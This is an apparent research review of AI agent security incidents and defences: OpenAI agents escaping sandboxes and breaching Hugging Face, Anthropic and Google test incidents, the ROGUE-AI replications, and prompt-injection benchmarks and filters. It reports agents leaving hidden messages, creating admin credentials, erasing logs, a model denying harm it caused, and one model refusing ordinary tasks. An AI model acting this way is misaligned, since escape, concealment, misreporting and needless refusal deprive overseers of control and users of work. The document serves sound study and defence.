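Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This failure involved no attacker, although the agents used an attacker's methods. They were looking for the answers to their test, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

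The repair of 5–6 July kept the agents contained for about two days. They then got out through a new flaw, so the fixes themselves may have held. OpenAI had blocked the known weaknesses but left the server within reach of agents that were good at finding new ones.

The repair also covered only what the responders understood. Agents had been leaving notes for each other in files on the server since May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see why this mattered at the time. After the repair, agents rebuilt their message board by putting messages in folder names.

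A threat model could have revealed much of this danger. OpenAI's designers had already considered uncontrolled outgoing traffic, which was one reason for having the package server. A diagram would have shown that the server connected supposedly isolated sandboxes to the outside and to each other. No threat model would have listed the particular flaws, because even the server's maker didn't know about them. But a team doesn't need to know how the server might fail to ask what an agent could reach if it did.

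By the end of May, OpenAI could have responded to what agents were already doing, without having to predict it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI contained the activity on 20 July, 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the server.

### Removing the server

On 20 July OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in. It stopped the test, blocked outgoing connections, and required a stronger kind of sandbox for these workloads. It also removed Artifactory from the research environment.

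Besides closing the way in, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. A day earlier, agents running a different model had found key material that previous agents had left in a readable part of the server, and had used it to make themselves new administrator credentials.

Removing the server is the clearest example here of a fix with no known recurrence. Later reports describe other escapes, but none through Artifactory. The success is narrow, and it is unsurprising because agents could no longer reach the server. The fix also depended on OpenAI being willing to give up a service its researchers used every day.

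In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused one type of training for models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its own environments and tested them with attacks. OpenAI hasn't estimated how much time or money the same protections would have taken if it had built them at the start, so these delays don't show how much retrofitting added.

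### The September escape and offline training

On 20 September a research model escaped containment again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in DNS filtering, which controls which site names a program can look up. The gap gave the model limited internet access. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient.

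The September gap was a configuration error, a different weakness from the July flaws. But the safeguards had still failed in the broader sense, because a model meant to be isolated had reached the internet. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's headline. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training.

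OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Condon connects the pause to a separate disclosure about agents that behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. According to OpenAI's later account, quoted in The Tribune, the pause began with the September escape and ended 11 days later, on 1 October.

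Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. In one experiment, agents passed information between isolated environments through small differences in processor timing, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI fixed the problems it found.

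OpenAI also restricted what the agents could reach. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages. This limits the training, because a stored page can't respond like a live website, but it also means that an agent working normally has no outside system to interfere with. The fix still depends on the isolation working, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several layers of it.

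Reports from late October mention no escape in the about three weeks since training resumed. Two months passed between the containment of 20 July and the September escape, so three weeks is too short to show that the new arrangement is better, although there is good reason to expect it to be.

Outside evidence on the fixes is limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

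### Anthropic's and Google's tests

The agents at OpenAI had to break through a boundary. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic and Google cases, by contrast, the boundary was missing from the start.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described an offline simulation, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and had live internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. In another, a model that had been told it was in an exercise published a malicious package in a public library of Python software.

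The missing controls were a check that the environment was offline and a limit, enforced outside the model, on which systems the model could attack. A threat model would plausibly have revealed both gaps. Somebody can write down the assumption that the sandbox has no internet access and test it by trying to open a connection. Searching for each invented company before the test could also have uncovered the name clash.

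Anthropic paused its external security tests of unreleased models and then made several changes:

- stronger isolation for high-risk tests
- checks of the environment before each test
- clearer instructions about which targets are in scope
- checks that each task is solvable
- classifiers that block suspicious tool calls, stop the task and alert staff
- continuous monitoring of what models do

The solvability check addresses a problem that OpenAI also had, where some of its agents faced impossible tasks and kept looking for ways around the obstacle. Giving agents an approved way to abandon a task removes one reason to probe the boundary, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the probing.

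Raftari, whose material runs to 21 September, describes no new incident at Anthropic after these changes. The company disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, but it had happened in January, so it doesn't mean that the fixes failed. Anthropic found it when it went back to sessions that the first review had left out.

That review had covered 141,006 sessions and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 sessions. At that rate, if incidents were spread evenly and independently, another 10,000 sessions would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one, so leaving out even a small share of sessions could miss an incident.

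Google's case looks similar, but much less is public. In May 2026 its Gemini model accessed the systems of three real organisations during tests by the company Irregular. The model guessed a password in one case and used passwords or keys it found in public code in the other two. Google says Gemini believed the sites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Stopping limited the harm, but the model had already gained access. Raftari found no technical report from Google, so it isn't possible to judge what the company fixed.

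### Removing authority or recognising bad behaviour

These companies used both structural controls and controls that depend on recognition. The table compares the fixes for which there is some account of what happened later.

| Fix | What it does | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5–6 July: block known flaws in the package server | Removes some authority, but leaves the server within reach | Agents found a new way out by 8 July |
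| OpenAI, from 20 July: remove the package server | Removes authority | No reported escape through it |
| OpenAI, after July: restrict outgoing connections | Removes authority where the settings are correct | A model found a gap on 20 September |
| OpenAI, after July: monitor agents' reasoning and actions | Recognises bad behaviour | Would have caught the July incident, in OpenAI's own analysis |
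| OpenAI, October: train without live internet | Removes authority | No reported escape in the first three weeks |
| Anthropic, by the end of August: isolate and check test environments | Removes authority and tests that it is gone | No new incident reported by 21 September |
| Anthropic, by the end of August: block suspicious tool calls | Recognises bad behaviour | No new incident reported by 21 September |

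Removing a service entirely worked best in this small group. Restricting access to a service that remained worked less well, both in July and in September. Structural controls can still work, but only if the code and settings behind them are right, and these agents were unusually good at finding mistakes. A limit inside the shop's payments service would have to stop a much less capable opponent.

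Anthropic made the two fixes at about the same time, so if no further incident occurs, nobody outside the company will know which fix was responsible.

OpenAI has tested some of its recognition controls against records of the July incident. It says its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

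These results are encouraging but easy to overrate, because the company already knew what had happened when it looked for ways to detect it, and the agents in the old records weren't trying to avoid the new monitors. The models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs, so future agents might well try to hide from the monitors. Measuring how well the monitors work against such agents would require tests in which the agents can adapt.

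Staff also have to act on alerts. OpenAI received one on 27 June but let the test continue. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter more than a better detector, because responders had already used the June alert to find the right test and server.

OpenAI now wants several overlapping controls that don't depend on each other. Suppose three barriers each let through one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all depend on the same server, an agent that takes over that server could get past all three at once, and the figure could be close to one in ten. Artifactory was close to being such a shared server in July, because it supplied software, offered a route to the internet and carried the agents' messages.

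Raftari extends the same idea into a more general argument that companies have relied on "reactive containment", repairing the last hole and carrying on, and should have to prove the boundary works before, during and after each test. He proposes, among other things, that a company resume only when its fix addresses the cause and a supervised attack has confirmed that the new boundary works. OpenAI's two restarts fit this proposal. The tests resumed a day after the July patches and failed the next day, while the October restart followed a large exercise in attacking the new defences.

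That is one author's conceptual argument, and Raftari says nobody has yet tested his framework. His formulas also don't suit overlapping barriers that an agent has to get past one after another, where an extra barrier should help. He suggests scoring each layer of protection from 0 to 1 and taking either the lowest score or, if failures are roughly independent, the product of the scores. Three layers at 0.9 give a product of about 0.73, and a fourth at 0.9 would reduce it to about 0.66, which makes sense for parts that must all work but not for overlapping barriers. The lowest score can't rise when a layer is added either.

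### Whether anyone could have known

Bonner calls the Amazon and Meta incidents "in hindsight, preventable". Almost any incident looks preventable afterwards, because by then people know which of the many possible problems mattered. OpenAI says it recognised some of the early signals only in hindsight.

A stricter test is whether someone had written down the threat or seen it happen before the incident. Amazon passes because it already required approval when people made the same changes. OpenAI's July incident also passes, since an internal team had seen forbidden internet access in May. The September escape came after the company had announced a plan to close indirect routes to the internet.

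In these three incidents, the company had a reason to know about the danger, and the difficulty was applying that knowledge everywhere and in time. A threat model would have helped only if it had led someone to require the approval, remove the server or check the settings. The Anthropic case is harder to classify, because the failed assumption was stated in the prompts but there is no evidence that anyone had questioned it. The published accounts of the Meta and Google cases contain too little information to apply the test.

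Even this test favours threat modelling somewhat, because it covers only threats that came true. A list written in April might have included the package server among 200 other items, and a reasonable team could have started with something else.

### What incident reports leave out

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report on a compromised agent should contain. There is no standard for such reports yet. The researchers argue that existing formats suit systems where one input leads to one output, while an agent's incident unfolds over many steps. They want reports to cover:

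- everything the agent read, including memory and outside data, and where it came from
- the tools it could use and the ones it did use
- how independently it was meant to act and how independently it acted in practice
- whose identity and permissions it used for each call
- messages between agents, and the trust boundaries between components

The third item would have been informative at Amazon, where engineers had to go through an approval step but the agent reportedly did not. The fourth would help identify a confused deputy.

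Much of this information is lost unless someone saves it at the time. The text in an agent's prompt may exist only while the task runs. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify entries for tool calls, memory changes or delegated tasks. An attacker who plants false information slowly might not be discovered until the logs are gone.

More detailed records carry risks, because they can contain personal data and trade secrets, and a compromised agent may alter them. Pustozerova and colleagues collected expert opinion and didn't test whether their list would help anyone understand or prevent an incident. The items on the list also concern the incident itself, so judging a fix would require a later entry with the date of the change, the result of a new test and any similar events since.

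Even the long investigations of the Hugging Face attack provide little evidence of whether the fixes worked. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but neither fix, since the first ended on 6 July and the second began on 20 July. Most of what is known about whether they worked comes from OpenAI.

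### Why cases can't settle the question

Failures get more attention than successes. If a company adds a spending limit after a mistake and the limit works for five years, there is nothing to report. The escape in September made international news because the earlier safeguards had failed. Counting only the fixes that make the news would therefore make retrofitted controls look worse than they are.

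These cases are also poor evidence of how well designed-in controls work, because a company that restricts its agent before release and never has an incident doesn't appear among them. If one in a hundred carefully designed agents fails and one in ten of the others does, a collection of failures will still include both kinds, and it won't show how many of each succeeded.

Many failures also go undisclosed or undetected. Google did not initially disclose its three incidents because it had concluded that the organisations weren't harmed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but only a few of those incidents have a detailed public account. In a survey by HiddenLayer, 31% of organisations couldn't tell whether they had had a security breach involving an agent. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents won't solve this problem, because it doesn't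 cover EchoLeak and similar vulnerabilities unless they cause a kind of harm the Act lists.

The best-documented cases are unusual because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing very capable models, with safeguards deliberately reduced, on tasks that rewarded breaking into systems. These cases tested isolation severely, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a shop could successfully add a refund limit to an agent that answers email.

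Above all, none of these systems has a matching version that had the controls from the start. Researchers would need one, with the same models and tasks, to learn whether OpenAI's late controls worked worse than early ones would have. OpenAI's research environment and the models running in it also changed in other ways between July and October. Researchers can build a comparison for a small system, and they have rebuilt Replit's deleted database as a controlled test, but doing the same for an entire research cluster would be difficult.

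## Tests of added and built-in defences on agents

A past incident can't be rerun to see how it would have ended with a different password or an extra approval step. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran agents through them repeatedly. Their system, ROGUE-AI, pairs each rebuilt incident with a matched control, a copy that lacks only the hazard reported as the cause.

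### Rebuilding an incident with and without its hazard

In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The application's tests use the live site's database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The matched control differs only in that the tests use a temporary database.

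The researchers measure the effect of a hazard on a given model as:

effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

The researchers chose which sessions had the hazard, rather than comparing companies that happened to have it with companies that didn't, so better staff or an easier task can't explain the difference. In the Replit replication, the five models tested wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. The models differed a lot, and one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, never wiped the records in 60 further sessions.

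After each session, ordinary code checks the files, databases and sent messages to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own reports would be unreliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of its final message or denied it in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Before testing any model, the researchers run a scripted reckless agent. It must cause the harm when the hazard is present but not in the control. An ordinary way of doing the task must also lead to the hazard, and a build must not add any pressure or prohibition that the report doesn't mention.

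### How often current models repeat the mistake

ROGUE-AI produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each model ran three times in every version of each replication.

| Model | Sessions with harm, hazard present | Sessions with harm, hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

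Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, counting a replication as reproduced if even one session caused harm. The five models reproduced it in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. The other 39 successes came from a later round, in which older or weaker models reproduced 23 with the builds unchanged and 16 more succeeded after repairs to the builds, such as giving the agent more turns. The 89% is good evidence that the reports describe real mechanisms, but the 53% and the rates in the table are more useful for judging the risk with current models.

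Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. A team would therefore probably gain more by changing what its agent can reach than by switching between these five models. Newer models may still help somewhat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other models. But the researchers had to leave out 30 replications in which the Claude developer's safety filter returned empty replies.

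### Accidents in the incident record

Of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication, 72 had caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only two were prompt injection. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a test copy, and taking high-impact actions without the limit or confirmation a person would normally face.

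Demonstrations by security researchers account for 89 of the 199 incidents, and 76 of those 89 were prompt injection. Most of what has gone wrong in practice was different, so a team that builds its threat model from published attacks would miss it.

The figure of 62 out of 72 probably overstates the share of accidents somewhat, because a company notices at once when its database disappears but may never notice that a hidden instruction made an agent copy some addresses. The labels are also uncertain. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, it agreed with the original label in 66 cases on whether an attacker was present.

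For all five models, replications without an attacker caused more harm than replications of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker and in none of its 138 sessions with injected instructions. However, when an attacker supplied a malicious tool or package that the user then installed, the five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. With all kinds of attack combined, attackers and accidents caused similar amounts of harm.

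### Defences taken from the reports

The researchers also ran 62 replications with defences taken from the original report or the vendor's fix, such as separate credentials or a confirmation step. For 25 of these, they wrote an adaptive variant, which changes the case to get around the defence. The table adds up the results for the five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the adaptive variant |
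|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 18% to 33% without a defence, which cover all 108 replications. Some of the defended replications may have caused little harm even without a defence. The adaptive column is more informative because it shows how much protection remains when an attacker tries to get around the defence.

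"Checks on tool calls" includes structural controls, such as spending caps and restricted credentials, and lists of forbidden actions, which work by matching text. Wang and colleagues explain that the adaptive variants got through where a check matched only one form of an action that could take others. For instance, one check looked for account balances in outgoing messages but didn't inspect attachments. The 28% is therefore weak evidence about a refund limit, which counts money whatever form the request takes.

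Another replication compared two versions of the same control against an attacker who changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the description, checked at every call. Both versions run outside the model and take about the same effort, but only the second checks the description, which an attacker can change.

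The perfect score for confirmation depends on a simulated user who approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired or distracted. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) report in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* that users of the code editor Cursor often approve commands out of habit. Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks when the simulated user had to confirm actions, although the other four models completed most of theirs.

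### Warnings that name the hazard

Wang and colleagues also tested why agents took the harmful step. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications in which it usually caused harm, mostly without an attacker, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
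| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | about 2% to 62% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note was a warning that running the tests would delete the live database. Repeating the rule against changes helped much less, probably because the agent didn't identify running a test as a breach of that rule. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions across two models, the hazard had already appeared in a tool output, but the agent never named it before acting.

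A team has to know about a hazard before it can write a warning. If it knows that its tests delete the live database, it can give the tests a different database instead. The matched control had this setup, and harm was almost absent there. Warnings make more sense for hazards that take weeks to remove, such as the shop's shared password. They are easy to add late, but they only work if the model acts on them. In a separate analysis of individual harmful steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the hazard but went ahead in 22 of 49 sessions.

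The researchers also rebuilt the agents' message board from the Hugging Face incident. When a settings file listed the board, 11 of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed posted requests for it. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without the key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. None of 70 agents posted when the file listed a read-only service instead. The rule was therefore a poor substitute for keeping the board out of reach. The run with the rule also used more agents and an extra sentence about scoring, so it doesn't show that the rule increased posting.

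### Models that test other models

ROGUE-AI uses language models for nearly everything except deciding whether harm occurred. Models searched for the reports, checked them against their sources, labelled the causes, built the replications and reviewed the builds. This let a small team cover many incidents, at $3.28 per replication, but it adds errors at several stages.

The researchers measured some of these errors. One of them read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and cause. The automatic review rejected all 8 faulty builds in a test set, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. A different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals. The two versions caused harm at the same overall rate, but agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The harm rate of a single replication therefore depends heavily on which model built it, while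 averages over many replications look more stable.

In seven replications, every control differed from the incident version in some way besides the hazard. In two others, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm, whatever the model decided.

The agents also worked in simplified environments. As a check, the researchers ran 10 replications in two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, close to the rates for the same models in ROGUE-AI (3 and 4 of 30). The similar rates are reassuring, but all the harm in the products came from a single replication.

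### How AgentDojo scores an attack

The prompt injection replications mostly used fixed text, so they don't show what a determined attacker could achieve. Most research on that question uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces built for testing attacks and defences. Its four environments cover office work, team chat, travel and banking, with 97 ordinary tasks such as paying a bill described in a file.

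A test case combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal in the same environment, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text sits in something the agent reads while doing the task. The office environment has 40 tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629. Code then checks the state of the environment and calculates:

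- the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- the share of cases in which it completes the task correctly despite an attack
- the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is reached

A defence needs to score well both at stopping attacks and at letting the agent complete its tasks. If the shop's agent never replied to anyone, no attack would succeed, but the agent would be useless to the owner.

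### CaMeL's security and its lost tasks

CaMeL, which fixes the plan before reading any untrusted text and tracks where each value came from, does very well against injected instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an agent with CaMeL. But the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing system completed 59. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also presents a competing system, reports that an agent with CaMeL completed 31% of tasks.

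Competitors have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and the details suggest that some of the loss comes from a poor fit with particular models. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which both the attack on CaMeL and the user's task failed. In 84% of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. Much of the low attack success rate therefore came from agents that stopped early.

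Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, found a smaller loss. They tested multi-agent systems on industrial maintenance tasks, first adding a description of what each tool returns because CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any output. With CaMeL on each agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they had switched off CaMeL's data policies, and strict policies could block more tasks.

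The loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve, but it is still substantial for a general assistant. The shop can avoid most of it because a developer can write and test the shop's few programs by hand.

CaMeL's security also depends on its settings. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. In the shop, this would be a false record of a lost parcel. The attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal setting and never against its strict setting, which also tracks how data influences the program's choices. Every other defence in the comparison let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of the attacks.

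Lighter structural controls can preserve more of the agent's usefulness. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Its developers report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3% (quoted in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, 2026).

The loss is not that small for every kind of work. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested Progent on more open-ended tasks. An agent on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. Permissions are hard to set when nobody knows in advance which tools a task will need. A support agent with a few standard jobs is closer to the earlier case, where the loss was small.

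### Filters against attackers who adapt

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and against an adaptive one, in which a language model revised the hostile text over six rounds. The model learned only whether each attempt succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker far more computing power and, for filters, feedback on how suspicious the text looked. Both groups tested the filters PIGuard and Protect AI.

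| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack, six rounds | Adaptive attack, large resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | over 90% |

The last column comes from a different study with a different model, so the exact size of the gaps means little, but their direction is clear. A filter can look perfect in a test with fixed attacks even though a patient attacker would often get through.

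Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including some designed to stop people from misusing a chatbot directly. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. In a competition to break the defences, over 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. The study is strong evidence against relying on recognising attacks, but it did not test permissions, because none of the 12 defences was a structural design like CaMeL.

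These results describe a worst case. The shop's attackers would rarely have so much computing power or see a filter's scores, and a filter can still stop careless attempts. But even the six-round attack took few resources. With PIGuard or Protect AI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because these filters removed harmless text along with the attacks.

The structural designs resisted attacks better in Ma and colleagues' tests. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE, which blocks sensitive details that don't trace back to the user, kept attack success low and reduced task completion by no more than seven percentage points on AgentDojo. Some of the researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. DRIFT combines limits on actions with a model that checks for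 conflicting instructions. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

PIGuard also missed more attacks when the user left more for the agent to decide. It let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks when the user had asked the agent to do whatever some document said, but 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. An open-ended instruction such as "deal with the inbox" is the harder case for a filter.

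### Resistance trained into the model

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, and the shop doesn't have to install this defence. Models tested in 2026 without any added defence did much better than older models.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, for comparison | One fixed attack in each of 949 cases | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | One fixed attack in each of 949 cases | 1.5% |
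| GPT-5.5 | One fixed attack in each of 949 cases | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed text from incident reports, 138 sessions | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Six rounds of revision for each attacker goal, 389 cases | About 2% |

The rows with 949 cases come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who spread AgentDojo's tasks over several agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models in ROGUE-AI. The Haiku figure follows from Ma and colleagues' results for each type of task.

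A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that an agent resists attacks well, because an agent that refuses a task can't be hijacked while doing it. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. Even at a success rate of 1.5% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

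Zero successes in 949 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and this applies only to attacks like those in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general robustness, and cite a large adaptive test that found some successful attacks against every leading model it covered. In earlier work, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to raise the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, from 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%.

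Models trained to resist injected instructions also remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The tests with false data used GPT-5.2, which its developer had already trained to resist injection, and most defences still let through more than a fifth of the attacks. In ROGUE-AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injected instruction but caused harm in 62% of sessions with malicious components.

### An experiment on timing

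None of these studies tests the same control added at different times with everything else unchanged. ROGUE-AI comes closest, because many of its defences were fixes that companies had made after an incident. But the researchers tested each one in a newly built simulation, where no other program relied on the old permissions and no employee had got used to them. The results show whether a control works once it is in place, but not whether a team can install it properly on an agent that has been in use for two years.

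An experiment on timing could use the shop's agent:

1. Recruit teams of developers, give them all the same description of the agent, and assign them at random to an early or a late group.
2. Give the early group a specification for a separate, read-only database account and a narrow lookup tool before they write any code.
3. Have every team extend the system over several months with label printing, monthly accounts and a sales summary, while staff use it for daily work.
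4. Give the late group the same specification at the end of that period, and record how long the change takes and whether they withdraw the old password.
5. Have testers who don't know which group a system belongs to run the same adaptive attacks, accidents and ordinary tasks on all of them.

The effect of timing would then be:

effect of delay = Pr(harm | control added late) − Pr(harm | control added early)

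Two more groups should do the same with an email filter. Otherwise, any difference could be specific to one type of control. The researchers would need to separately count any harm during the months when the late groups had no control, because a control that works perfectly may be added only after the customer list has leaked.

The experiment would need about 16 teams in each group, or 64 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point effect of delay. This assumes that the final harm rates of teams within a group have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

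Using coding agents instead of human teams would make the experiment much cheaper, and ROGUE-AI suggests that agents can build systems of this size. The experiment could then show whether old code makes a permission harder to restrict, but not whether staff would keep using the old password.

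## What ordinary software shows about early and late security

The agent studies don't establish how timing affects security controls, but developers have been fixing ordinary software early and late for decades, and researchers have studied the records. They have examined how much more work a late fix takes and whether it protects anything. These are separate questions, because the amount of work a late control takes doesn't determine how well it works.

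### Where the multiples of 40 and 100 come from

Advocates of early security often claim that a late fix costs 40 or 100 times as much as an early one. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly all the citations for this claim to *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, or to his related work. One chart based on the book shows the cost of correcting a mistake in the requirements (the description of what the software should do) rising 40-fold by the time users test the product before release. Another shows a 100-fold rise on large projects, also before release.

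Boehm's data came from large systems at four companies, including IBM and Bell Labs, in the 1970s. He first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still worked with punch cards. The companies' individual data points aren't available, and for two of the four it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. Boehm's figures for small projects rose less steeply.

Much of the later support is weaker than it looks. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine studies as evidence, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Several of the others were made-up examples. Staff from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that defects on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery, but gave no raw data. At a NASA space centre, by contrast, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late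 in one.

People also quote a 2002 report that NIST commissioned on the cost of poor software testing. It isn't among the nine sources of real project data that Menzies and colleagues identified, though their search was not exhaustive. In *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, Laurent Bossavit criticises at greater length how people repeat such figures without checking their origin.

The reasoning behind the claim is still plausible, though the size of the multiple is poorly supported. Changing one sentence in the requirements can require changes to hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests, much as the shop's shared password became harder to replace with each program that used it.

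### What 171 projects recorded

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams logged their working time in minutes and recorded the stage at which each defect arose and the stage at which they removed it. The researchers then divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. These are some of the median times per defect:

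| Origin of the mistake | Found in an early review | Found in a late test |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant difference in the study was that planning mistakes took three times as long to fix in the first tests of the code as in the first review. Fix times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a moderate increase, but it would have been obvious if fixes had typically taken 40 times as long. Slow fixes didn't show a 40-fold increase either. For mistakes in the requirements, the 90th percentile fix time rose from 42 minutes to 126.

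The projects were much smaller than Boehm's, with a median of six people and about two months of work. All the teams used a method that emphasises early review, and two of the researchers worked for the organisation that developed it. So Boehm's multiples may have been right for large projects in the 1970s and still not apply to a small team today.

The study has defect categories for documentation, program logic and configuration, among others, but none for security, and its data ends before release. It therefore can't show how much work it would take the shop to split a password after six months of use. Its results are still a reason not to treat the "100 times" figure as a law.

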